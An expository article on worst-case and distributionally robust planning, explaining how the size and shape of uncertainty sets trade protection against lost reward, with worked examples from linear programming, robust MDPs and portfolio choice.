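# Over-conservatism and competitiveness in agents that plan for the worst case

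## What does a designer choose when building an agent that plans for the worst case?

Planning for the worst case is a way to choose an action when nobody knows the exact probabilities of the outcomes. The agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, works with a set of models that all fit the evidence. It calculates how each action would fare under the model least favourable to it, then takes the action with the best of these results.

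*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958, in a study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Economists came to it through Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and in 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler published a theory of choice that accommodates this preference. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, use worst-case planning for agents with limited data.

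An agent that plans for the worst case can be too cautious. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimization, which ignores probabilities and guards against every parameter value in a set. According to Kuhn and colleagues, treating all these values equally can make the method overly conservative in practice. This concern led researchers to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which guards against the worst probability distribution in a set instead of the worst single outcome. DRO can still be too conservative. The designer must decide how many distributions to include, and an agent that guards against too many gives up reward for unnecessary protection.

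### The worst-case rule

An agent that trusts a single model P̂ picks the action a with the highest expected reward under P̂. The worst-case rule, or maximin, puts a set U of models in place of P̂:

choose the a that maximizes min { E_P[R(a)] : P ∈ U }

Here E_P[R(a)] is the average reward of action a if P is the true model. U is the uncertainty set, which much of the optimization literature calls an ambiguity set.

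The agent assumes the worst about which model in U is correct, but not about how chance events turn out under that model. If U contains only a model of a fair coin, the agent accepts a gamble on the coin as readily as any maximizer of expected reward. It becomes cautious only where the models in U disagree, and only to the extent that their disagreement affects the reward.

Reward estimates contain errors, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate from among many tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse, and it is closely related to what machine-learning researchers call overfitting. To counter it, a worst-case agent lowers each estimate, and lowers it more where there is less data.

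### Centre, shape and radius

The rule does not specify U. The designer defines it by choosing a nominal model as the centre, a shape for the set around that model, and a radius that determines how far the set extends.

The nominal model is the best single estimate, usually the frequencies in the data. If an action succeeded in 80 of 100 trials, the nominal success probability by this method is 0.8. A Bayesian who began with a uniform prior would use the posterior mean instead, 81/102 or about 0.794. With this much data, the difference is small.

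The radius matters much more. At radius zero, the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model, so the agent maximizes expected reward under that model. At the other extreme, the data no longer affect the decision. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that, as the radius goes to infinity, an investor's best choice is to split the money equally among all the assets.

As for the shape, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, ask that the set agree with the data, that it have a statistical meaning, and that it leave a problem which a computer can solve in reasonable time. One common choice uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P departs from the nominal P̂:

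KL(P, P̂) = Σ P(z) · log( P(z) / P̂(z) )

The sum runs over the outcomes z, and the logarithm is natural. The KL ball of radius r contains every P with KL(P, P̂) ≤ r. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has an example with four states and nominal probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. A ball of radius 0.1 contains (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15), whose divergence is about 0.025, but excludes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), whose divergence is about 1.06.

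An outcome with probability zero in the nominal model has probability zero in every distribution in the KL ball, however large the radius. If the nominal model consists of observed frequencies and the data contain no disaster, the agent will not plan for one. Exchanging P and P̂ in the formula gives a different set, which Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. It includes distributions that give positive probability to outcomes that never occurred.

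The Wasserstein distance takes account of how different the outcomes are from one another. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. Let γ(ẑ, z) be the amount of sand that goes from place ẑ in the pile P̂ to place z in the pile P, and let d(ẑ, z) be the distance between the two places. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

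W(P, P̂) = min over γ of Σ γ(ẑ, z) · d(ẑ, z)

(A more general version raises d to a power p and takes the p-th root of the sum.) The Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every P with W(P, P̂) ≤ r. These distributions can give probability to disasters absent from the data, but moving probability to an outcome uses more of the radius the farther that outcome is from what did occur. The designer has to choose d, which means judging which outcomes are alike.

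*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues for Wasserstein balls over KL balls, which it says leave out too many relevant distributions. It reports a numerical test in which the worst case under the reversed KL divergence fell into disconnected pieces, while the Wasserstein worst case looked more realistic. The test is evidence about how plausible the worst cases are, but it does not establish that the agent earns more.

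A designer can also start from coverage, the probability 1−δ that the set contains the true model. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe sets of the form

{ P : Σ |P(z) − P̂(z)| ≤ ψ }

with ψ as the radius. For a confidence region, the designer picks ψ so that, whatever the truth is, at least a share 1−δ of the datasets it could generate would lead to a set that contains it. For a Bayesian credible set, the designer starts from a prior, updates it on the one dataset at hand, and takes the smallest ψ at which the posterior probability of the set reaches 1−δ. These categories overlap with the balls above: a KL ball is itself an approximate confidence region if the designer derives its radius from the desired coverage.

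Most agents of interest make more than one decision, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that these transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and it looks for the policy, or plan of action, with the highest worst-case total reward. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, "Nature", then picks the transition probabilities that hurt the agent most. Even finding that worst case can be computationally intractable for a general uncertainty set, so researchers usually assume rectangularity, which lets Nature choose the worst case separately for each state, or for each state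 and action.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions. The familiar one succeeds 70% of the time, a rate established by a long record. The new one has succeeded in 80 of 100 trials. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an action's expected reward equals its probability of success. An agent that trusts the nominal model compares 0.8 with 0.7 and takes the new action.

Now let the designer put a KL ball around the nominal model. With only two outcomes, a model of the new action is a single number q, its probability of success, and the divergence becomes

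KL(q, 0.8) = q · log(q / 0.8) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / 0.2)

The worst case is the lowest q at which this is at most the radius. For two outcomes, Ben-Tal and colleagues' formula gives a radius of χ²/(2n), where n is the number of trials and χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom stays below with probability 1−δ.

At 95% confidence, χ² is 3.84 and the radius is 3.84/200, or 0.0192. Putting q = 0.718 into the divergence gives −0.0776 + 0.0969, or about 0.019, so the worst case is 0.718. This exceeds the familiar action's 0.7, so the agent takes the new action. At 99% confidence, χ² is 6.63, the radius is 0.0332 and the worst case is 0.691, so the agent stays with the familiar action. The choice switches at a radius of about 0.028, where the worst case equals 0.7.

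| Confidence level | Radius | Worst case for the new action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (nominal model only) | 0 | 0.800 | new |
| 90% | 0.0135 | 0.732 | new |
| 95% | 0.0192 | 0.718 | new |
| 98.2% | 0.0282 | 0.700 | either |
| 99% | 0.0332 | 0.691 | familiar |
| 99.9% | 0.0541 | 0.659 | familiar |

The hundred trials, the rewards and the rule are the same in every row. Only the designer's confidence level differs, and nothing in the data makes 95% or 99% the right choice.

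How the designer constructs the set can also change the decision. Petrik and Russell give a formula for confidence regions that holds at any sample size. For this one uncertain action, at 95% confidence, the formula gives ψ = 0.296. The success rate can fall by half that amount, to about 0.65, so the agent refuses. With a 95% credible set from a uniform prior, the success rate can fall only to about 0.72, so the agent accepts.

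### When caution is excessive

Whether the refusal at 99% is a mistake depends on what protection the designer wanted. An agent is over-conservative if a smaller uncertainty set would improve its actual performance and still give that protection.

Suppose the true success rate of the new action is 0.8. The agent that refuses it loses ten successes in every hundred decisions, but that loss alone does not make the agent over-conservative. If a success rate below 0.7 would be ruinous, and the designer wanted 99.9% assurance against it, then no set small enough to permit the new action would have given that assurance. The designer may reasonably accept the lost successes in exchange for the protection.

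Suppose instead that the designer wanted 99% assurance that the true rate is no lower than the worst case in the set. The 99% set gives about 99.5%, because half of its 1% chance of missing the truth lies on the high side, where the new action is better than any model in the set predicts and the guarantee still holds. A 98% set leaves a 1% chance of error on the low side, which matches the designer's requirement. Its worst case is about 0.702, so the agent takes the new action. The margin is thin and depends on the large-sample approximation behind the χ² formula. Still, on these numbers the 99% set is over-conservative, because the agent gives up ten successes in a hundred for more assurance than the designer wanted.

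Petrik and Russell conclude that confidence regions are unnecessarily conservative for robust MDPs. A 95% confidence region gives 95% confidence that the worst-case return does not overstate the true return for all policies at once, but the designer needs this guarantee only for the policy that the agent will follow. They argue that the right set is the smallest one that still guarantees a lower bound on that policy's return.

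Performance "in truth" is the harder part of the definition to check, because nobody knows the truth when setting the radius. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) gives an example with portfolios built from ten stock and bond indices, using 300 monthly returns and weighing expected return against the probability of losing money. It tests uncertainty sets of three shapes, each at 200 sizes, and compares the results with an exact optimization that treats the historical returns as the true distribution.

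When history was exactly right, the exact method's probability of loss was at most two or three percentage points lower than that of two of the shapes. The remaining shape, which caps the total deviation across all assets, looked too conservative. The researchers then altered every return by a random amount of up to 2%. At least one of the robust methods now always did better than the exact one, and the results of the conservative-looking shape hardly changed. Caution that was wasteful with an exact historical record therefore became worthwhile once the record was slightly off. This was a single random trial, though the researchers call such results typical.

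### Caution about untried actions

The radius shrinks as the number of trials grows, which is much of why this approach appeals to AI safety researchers. Eight successes in ten trials give the same frequency as 80 in 100, but the worst-case success probability at 95% confidence is about 0.52 (the χ² formula is rough for so few trials) instead of 0.718, so an agent that would accept the new action after 100 trials would refuse it after ten. A worst-case agent thus avoids actions that might end badly when it has little evidence about them. Nobody has to list the bad outcomes in advance, as long as the agent's uncertainty set allows for them.

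Nobody could list every bad outcome in a complex environment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts from this problem and describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models and can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that has learned to expect high rewards and therefore avoids novel situations where it cannot rule out low ones. This agent also leaves exploration to mentors.

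The mentor is there because, without one, an agent that refuses the new action after ten trials would never try it again. Its radius would stop shrinking, so it would keep refusing even if the true success rate were 0.8.

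## How large must the set be to contain the truth?

The classical recipe is to pick the smallest radius that gives the uncertainty set a coverage of 1−δ. If the true model P* lies in the set U, no action can have a true expected reward below its worst case over the set:

if P* ∈ U, then E_P*[R(a)] ≥ min { E_P[R(a)] : P ∈ U } for every action a

Because the bound holds for every action at once, it holds for the one the agent picks, and the optimizer's curse cannot invalidate it. So with probability at least 1−δ, the agent's true expected reward is no lower than the worst-case value it calculated.

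The radius depends on how far observed frequencies tend to fall from the true probabilities. For each measure of distance between distributions, statisticians have an inequality that limits the chance that this distance exceeds r after n observations. Setting that limit equal to δ and solving for r gives the radius.

### KL balls and the number of outcomes

For the KL divergence, Ben-Tal and colleagues use the radius χ²/(2n). The two-outcome example in the previous section used a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. With k possible outcomes, there are k−1 degrees of freedom because the probabilities sum to 1, so any k−1 of them determine the last.

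The formula rests on a quadratic approximation. When P is close to P̂,

KL(P, P̂) ≈ ½ Σ (P(z) − P̂(z))² / P̂(z)

Multiplying the right-hand side by 2n gives a version of Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which in large samples follows the chi-squared distribution if P is the truth. Many other divergences have the same quadratic form near P̂ up to a constant factor, and the radius changes by that factor. For example, the radius for the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, is half the KL radius. So with plenty of data, switching between these divergences mainly rescales the radius and has little effect on the set.

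The number of outcomes, k, has a larger effect. With 100 observations and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.019 for two outcomes and 0.085 for ten. The mean of a chi-squared variable equals its degrees of freedom, so the radius grows roughly in proportion to k.

A designer who knows more about the problem can use a smaller set at the same confidence level. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the degrees of freedom need only match the number of unknown parameters. If demand can take ten levels, but the designer knows that the ten probabilities follow a curve with two unknown parameters, the radius falls from 0.085 to 0.030. The set loses its stated coverage if the true probabilities don't follow that curve.

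The χ² formula is also only a large-sample approximation. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe a correction for smaller samples, which made a significant difference in their inventory example only when there were few observations. No such correction helps when a possible outcome is missing from the data. If an outcome has a true probability of 1%, the chance that it never appears in 100 observations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. When it doesn't appear, the KL ball gives it zero probability and so excludes the true distribution, whatever the radius. A set meant to have 95% coverage therefore has at most 63% coverage overall.

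For a quantity that varies continuously, such as a price, a KL ball around the distribution of observed values contains the true distribution with probability zero, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*.

### The L1 bound for transition probabilities

In robust MDPs, designers often use the L1 distance, the sum of |P(z) − P̂(z)| over the outcomes. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate the standard bound, which Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. In its simplest form it is

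Pr( L1 distance ≥ r ) ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−n r² / 2)

The proof is short. The L1 distance is twice the largest error that the frequencies make about any group of outcomes, such as "state 1, 4 or 7 comes next". An L1 distance of r therefore means that the frequency of some group is off by r/2. For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of such an overestimate at no more than exp(−n r²/2). There are 2^k groups, and two of them (the empty group and the group of all outcomes) can never be off. Adding up the chances for the rest, a step known as a union bound, gives the result. Solving for the radius,

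r = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) / δ ) )

With 10 possible next states, 100 observations and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.93 and the radius is 0.45. Probability moved from one state to another counts twice in the L1 distance, once at each state. So in the worst case, up to 0.22 of the probability moves from the best next state to the worst.

| Possible outcomes | KL radius | L1 radius | Probability that can move within the L1 set |
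|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.616 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

All three rows assume 100 observations and δ = 0.05. (Petrik and Russell use 2^k instead of 2^k − 2, so their formula gave 0.296 for two outcomes in the previous section.) The KL figure for 100 outcomes is unreliable because the χ² approximation needs many observations of each outcome. The L1 bound holds at any sample size, but at 285 outcomes its radius passes 2, so the set contains every distribution and the 100 observations have no influence on the decision.

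A robust MDP needs such a set for each state-action pair. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 pairs, so the designer allows each set a failure probability of δ/40 to keep the chance that any of them fails to at most δ. With 100 observations per pair, this raises the radius from 0.45 to 0.52.

That rise is small because δ is inside a logarithm. For the same reason, cutting the failure probability for a single pair from one in twenty to one in a million raises the radius only from 0.45 to 0.64. The number of states has a much larger effect. Doubling it doubles the number of pairs to observe, and each pair needs about twice as many observations for the same radius because there are twice as many possible next states. Petrik and Russell conclude that the dataset must grow roughly with the square of the number of states.

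### Wasserstein balls and the number of dimensions

Wasserstein balls avoid the problem of the missing outcome. To set their radius, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a bound from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For data with d ≥ 3 dimensions (ten asset returns, say, make d = 10) and a radius of at most 1, the bound is

Pr( W(P*, P̂) ≥ r ) ≤ c₁ · exp(−c₂ n r^d)

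Setting the right-hand side to δ gives

r = ( ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂ n) )^(1/d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of dimensions and on how rare extreme values are. The bound requires extreme values to be very rare, which is always true when the data have a fixed range.

With n samples in d dimensions, the radius of the set shrinks like n^(−1/d) when d is greater than 2, and like n^(−1/2) in one dimension. Halving the radius therefore takes four times the data in one dimension and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the data in ten. A company with 1,000 daily records in ten dimensions would need about a million, or some 2,800 years of records, to halve the radius.

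A better proof would not remove this problem. Fournier and Guillin give an example in which the data spread evenly over a cube. Cutting each side of a ten-dimensional cube in half makes 1,024 smaller cubes. If 1,024 observations fall at random, about 37% of the small cubes stay empty. The true distribution has probability in those empty cubes, and much of it lies a good part of a small cube's width from the nearest observation. The distance between the data and the truth measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other, so it is proportional to that width. Halving the width requires cutting each side into four, which makes about a million cubes to fill. In this example, the average distance therefore cannot fall faster than n^(−1/d) for n observations in d dimensions.

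Some distributions are easier to learn. Fournier and Guillin note that if the truth has only two possible values, the average distance falls like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Knowing how the variables affect one another can also help. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) restrict the set to distributions that obey a given system of causal equations, and report a radius that shrinks at a rate independent of the dimension. As with Ben-Tal and colleagues' two-parameter curve, the designer gets a smaller set by assuming more about the world. Ehyaei and colleagues also prove convergence as the data grow when the equations are themselves estimated.

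### Where the slack enters

These formulas usually produce a larger set than 1−δ coverage requires, partly because their constants are loose. Suppose ten next states are equally likely, which is close to the hardest case for the L1 distance. By a normal approximation, the observed frequencies fall within about 0.34 of the true probabilities in 95% of datasets with 100 observations, while the formula gives a radius of 0.45. The designer would need about 170 observations for the formula to give 0.34.

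The gap is wider for KL. Mardia and colleagues study the reversed divergence, KL(P̂, P), which has bounds that hold at any sample size. With ten outcomes, 100 observations and δ = 0.05, the textbook bound gives a radius of 0.32 and their improved bound gives 0.19. The χ² approximation, which has the same large-sample limit in both directions, gives 0.085. Some of that difference is needed for a guarantee that does not depend on a large sample, but much of it arises because the proofs give looser bounds than necessary. Mardia and colleagues also improve the L1 bound, but only when the number of outcomes is more than about four-fifths of the number of observations, so the 0.45 above does not change.

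The constants are even worse for Wasserstein balls. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write that c₁ and c₂ can be calculated from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but that the resulting ball misses the truth far less often than δ allows. They add that the formula uses nothing about the data except the sample size, so two datasets of the same size get the same radius even if one is much more informative. In practice, they advise choosing the radius by resampling the data. A later section describes this and other ways to get a smaller set.

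Union bounds also make the set larger than necessary. The L1 calculation uses two of them. The one over the 40 state-action pairs adds less than 0.001 to the radius compared with an exact calculation, if the data for the pairs are independent. The one over groups of outcomes adds much more, because the 1,022 groups overlap heavily. A single unlucky dataset gets many of them wrong together, and the sum counts that dataset once for each group. Petrik and Russell show that if the designer knows in advance how the next states rank from best to worst, only groups of the form "the best j states" matter, and there are about ten of these instead of about a thousand. With 40 pairs, the radius drops from 0.52 to 0.42. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, it drops from a meaningless 3.8 to 0.60.

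The largest excess often comes from guarding against distributions that do not affect the decision. An agent cares about one number for each action, its expected reward. A set that contains the whole true distribution protects every conceivable reward function, including ones that nobody will ever use. The cost is easy to work out for a KL ball with a small radius, where the worst case is approximately

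average reward − √χ² · (standard deviation of the reward) / √n

With ten outcomes at 95%, √χ² is 4.1, so the agent subtracts 4.1 standard errors from the average. An ordinary one-sided 95% bound for a single action fixed in advance subtracts 1.6. The wider margin takes about six times as much data to shrink to the same size. Even a union bound that covers the agent's choice among 40 actions needs only 3.0 standard errors. The margin for the whole distribution keeps growing with the number of outcomes, to about 11 standard errors for 100 outcomes (if the approximation still holds), while the margin for 40 actions stays at 3.0.

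Petrik and Russell measured the combined excess in simulations. In the simplest, one action led to five possible next states with values from 1 to 5. The designer wanted 95% confidence that the estimated return did not exceed the true one, so a correctly sized set should fail in about 5% of datasets. Confidence regions from the L1 bound failed in 0%, and so did Bayesian credible sets, so loose constants alone did not cause either result. Sets fitted to the five values failed in 5%. In two complete MDPs, though, even the fitted sets never failed. The problems were small, and each failure rate comes from one or two hundred simulated datasets, but the error is in the direction the theory predicts.

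### What coverage leaves open

High coverage does not make an action good. Even the set of all distributions, which makes the data irrelevant, has perfect coverage. What the designer gets is a floor under the expected reward, and the floor can be too low to be of use. It is also a floor under an average, so a single outcome can fall far below it. And in the fraction δ of datasets for which the set misses the truth, the guarantee puts no limit on how far the true reward can fall below the floor. (Often it does not fall below at all, since the truth may lie outside the set in a direction that favours the agent.)

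The guarantees from the KL, L1 and Wasserstein formulas also assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Successive observations of a market or a machine are rarely independent, and a hundred correlated readings may carry only as much information as ten independent ones. Fournier and Guillin extend their results on the average distance to some kinds of dependent data, but they prove the bound that sets the radius only for independent draws.

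The most serious assumption is that the future will follow the same distribution as the data. Ehyaei and colleagues introduce DRO to deal with both overfitting and shifts in the distribution, but a radius chosen for coverage accounts only for sampling error. Suppose that the probabilities of ten next states change by an L1 distance of 0.3 after the data collection ends. With 100 observations, the radius is 0.45 and the set may still include the new probabilities. With 10,000 observations, the radius is 0.045 and the set excludes them in at least 95% of datasets. The additional data make the agent more confident in outdated probabilities and remove its only protection against the change, which was the extra radius that looked wasteful at 100 observations.

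A designer who expects a shift can allow for it by adding its size to the radius, if the set is defined by L1 or Wasserstein distance. In the example, a radius of 0.045 + 0.3 = 0.345 covers the new probabilities with the original confidence. KL divergences cannot be added in this way. The 0.3 has to come from the designer's judgment or from experience of past changes, because the 10,000 observations were all drawn before the shift and contain no information about its size. Collecting more of them would not shrink that part of the radius.

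## What does a larger set cost in a single decision?

Researchers first measured the cost of caution in linear programming, where the uncertainty concerns the numbers in a planning problem. A linear program chooses quantities x₁, …, xₙ, such as the amounts of n products to make, to maximize profit under constraints like

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

Here aⱼ might be the steel needed for one unit of product j, and b the steel in stock. The planner has an estimate of each coefficient aⱼ and assumes the true value lies within dⱼ of it. The uncertainty set contains combinations of coefficients instead of probability distributions. The set grows if the planner allows larger errors, or more errors at once.

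### Guarding against every error at once

The model in Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, accepts a plan only if it satisfies the constraints for every combination of coefficients in the set. If each coefficient has its own range and no quantity is negative, this requirement becomes

(a₁ + d₁)x₁ + … + (aₙ + dₙ)xₙ ≤ b

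The planner acts as if every product needed the most steel it possibly could, all at the same time.

Ignoring the errors can be worse. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. *Robust Optimization*, a textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), describes one of them in detail. This program, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, that sum is the small difference between two totals of about 105,000 each. Most of the coefficients are like 15.79081, and they probably come from measurements or forecasts that are accurate to three or four digits at best. If every such coefficient is off by 0.1% in the harmful direction, one of the totals moves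 by 105, and the plan falls short by about 450% of the required amount. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the plan broke the constraint in half of 1,000 trials, and in 18% of the trials it fell short by more than 150% of the required amount.

In 13 of the 90 problems, errors of 0.01% could violate some constraint by more than 50%. But for every problem in the collection, a plan that could withstand errors of 0.1% gave up less than 1% of the objective.

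The textbook also argues for a margin beyond the known errors. Railway bridge engineers commonly make a bridge's bars 30 to 50% thicker than their calculations require, to allow for flaws in the model and rare conditions. A planner can get a similar margin by enlarging the uncertainty set.

### A budget for errors

Full protection sacrifices more performance when the possible errors are larger. It also guards against hundreds of unrelated errors all reaching their worst values together, which may be extremely unlikely. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let the planner choose how many coefficient errors to protect against at once.

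In a given plan, an error in coefficient j can add at most dⱼ|xⱼ| to the left side of the constraint. The planner chooses a budget Γ between 0 and n, ranks these amounts, and adds up the Γ largest. (If Γ is 2.5, the third largest counts for half.) The plan must then satisfy

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (sum of the Γ largest dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b

With Γ = 0 the planner trusts the estimates, and with Γ = n the constraint is Soyster's. The budget Γ therefore sets the size of the uncertainty set, as a radius would. The problem can still be written as a linear program, so large cases remain easy to solve.

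If no more than Γ coefficients are wrong, the plan is certain to satisfy the constraint. If more are wrong, it will probably still do so, because some errors offset others. Bertsimas and Sim assume that the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. The typical size of the total error then grows only like √n, while the worst case grows like n. They give a bound on the probability of violation that is approximately

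1 − Φ( (Γ − 1) / √n )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a bound of 1%, Γ has to be about 1 + 2.33√n. With 200 uncertain coefficients that is 33.9, so the planner needs to guard against only a sixth of them going fully wrong.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ for a violation bound of 1% | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
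| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

With five coefficients, the budget doesn't make the plan less conservative. If each coefficient is equally likely to be at either extreme, all five are at their worst 1 time in 32, or about 3%, which is more than 1%.

The savings in the lower rows depend on the errors being independent. If a faulty scale makes all 200 readings too low, the errors do not offset one another, and the probability of violation can reach one half even with the budget of 34.

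### What the protection cost

Bertsimas and Sim call the loss in the objective the price of robustness. They first measured it in a knapsack problem, where the planner chooses the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item could weigh up to 10% more or less than its estimate. Full protection reduced the selection's value by 5.5%. A budget of about 37, which holds the probability of exceeding the limit to 0.57%, reduced it by 1.54%. More than 70% of the loss under full protection therefore came from eliminating that remaining 0.57% risk.

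The same was not possible for PILOT4. Bertsimas and Sim allowed errors of 2% in its uncertain coefficients, twenty times the 0.1% in the textbook's calculation, and protection worsened the objective by about 7%. Each constraint has few uncertain coefficients, so anything close to a firm guarantee requires nearly full protection. The constraint described above has 27 uncertain coefficients, but only seven of them multiply nonzero quantities in the original plan, and one of those seven accounts for half of the possible error. Even a budget of 1 would therefore cover half of the worst case for that plan.

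In both problems, a larger budget at least lowered the risk. Bertsimas and Sim's third experiment, a portfolio of up to 150 stocks, shows that a larger budget does not always do so. The expected return per unit invested rises from 1.150 for the safest stock to 1.200 for the riskiest, while the standard deviation rises from 0.024 to 0.29. The investor maximizes the worst-case return, assuming that up to Γ stocks do badly.

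| Budget Γ | Best portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | riskiest stock only | 1.200 | 0.29 |
| 40 | all 150 stocks | 1.168 | 0.013 |
| 45 | safest stock only | 1.150 | 0.024 |

The first increase in caution is a good trade for most investors, since it cuts the standard deviation by more than 95% and lowers the expected return by about three cents. But going from 40 to 45 lowers the expected return and nearly doubles the standard deviation.

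This happens because the budget counts the number of stocks that fail. The diversified portfolio holds less of the riskier stocks, so each of its 150 stocks can lower the return by about the same amount, 0.001. Its worst-case return is 1.168 − 0.041, or 1.127, with 40 failures and 1.122 with 45. A portfolio of only the safest stock can have just one failure, so its worst case is 1.150 − 0.024, or slightly under 1.127, for any budget of at least 1. The single stock therefore becomes the better choice under the worst-case rule just above Γ = 40.

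In the simulations, each stock ended one standard deviation above or below its mean with equal probability, so the single stock returned 1.127 half of the time. By the formula above, the diversified portfolio has less than a one in a thousand chance of doing that badly. Raising the budget therefore slightly improved the investor's worst-case return but made the worst case much more likely.

The single stock does protect against a crash in which all the stocks fall together. If all 150 failed at once, the diversified portfolio would return about 1.014. An investor who expects such a crash could reasonably hold the single stock, but a budget of 45 is over-conservative for an investor who believes the stocks move independently.

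The set that seemed too conservative in the first section's ten-index test was also a budget set. Its results held up when Bertsimas and colleagues altered the returns by up to 5%, while the other methods' results deteriorated severely.

### Opposite portfolios from the same caution

Uncertainty about distributions can push an investor towards diversification instead. The first section mentioned that an investor with a very large radius splits the money equally. The proof, by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, shows where the pressure comes from. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r and a portfolio with weights w, they find that

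worst-case risk = risk under the nominal model + C · r · ‖w‖

The constant C depends on how the investor measures risk. In the simplest version, ‖w‖ is the largest weight in the portfolio. The worst distribution lowers the return of the largest holding, because a given shift does the most damage there. If half of the money is in one asset, a fall of one percentage point in its return lowers the portfolio's return by half a point. With seven equal holdings, the same fall lowers it by a seventh of a point. As r grows, the last term outweighs the estimates of risk and return from the data, and equal weights minimize that term.

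The result holds for several common measures of risk, including the average loss in the worst cases. *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2023) proves a similar limit for investors who maximize expected utility. Pflug and colleagues' argument does not extend to KL balls.

The equal split can become optimal at a modest radius. Pflug and colleagues used 151 weekly returns between 2007 and 2010 for seven indices, including stocks, government bonds, property and gold. When they measured risk as the average loss in the worst cases, the equal split became optimal at a radius of 0.026. That radius corresponds to distributions in which the seven weekly returns move by a combined 2.6 percentage points on average. Their theorem had guaranteed that the equal split would be optimal only from a radius of 0.073.

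An equal split can be a reasonable investment. Pflug and colleagues cite a comparison by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal in which no optimized strategy consistently beat it, apparently because errors in the estimates cancelled the benefit of optimizing. But they do not recommend the equal split in general. It ignores what the investor knows, so what they lose by choosing it depends on how much they could have learned from the data.

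Another set leads to the opposite portfolio. *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (Pflug and Pohl, 2017) considers an investor who knows the distribution of each asset's return but not how the assets move together. In the worst case they all rise and fall together, so spreading the money gives no protection, and the best choice is to put everything into the most attractive asset. This holds for risk measures under which diversifying among such assets brings no benefit, such as the average loss in the worst outcomes.

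Pflug and Pohl compared the two approaches on daily returns from 2016 for six stock indices. The portfolio based on the nominal model had more than half of its money in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. As the radius of a Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution grew, that share fell to one sixth. When the set instead allowed more uncertainty about the links between the indices, the share rose towards 100%. The more cautious portfolio therefore depends on which kind of uncertainty the designer increases.

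### Performance as the radius grows

These limits don't show how an intermediate radius performs under the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could measure this because they chose the distribution of their simulated market. The market had ten assets, and the riskier ones had higher average returns. The investor saw 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns and sought to minimize the expected loss plus ten times the average loss in the worst 20% of outcomes. They repeated the experiment with 200 datasets and a range of Wasserstein radii.

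For each amount of data, performance under the true distribution improved as the radius grew to a critical value, then declined. A radius of zero left the investor exposed to the optimizer's curse, so some caution improved performance by the investor's own measure, even without counting the guarantee as a benefit.

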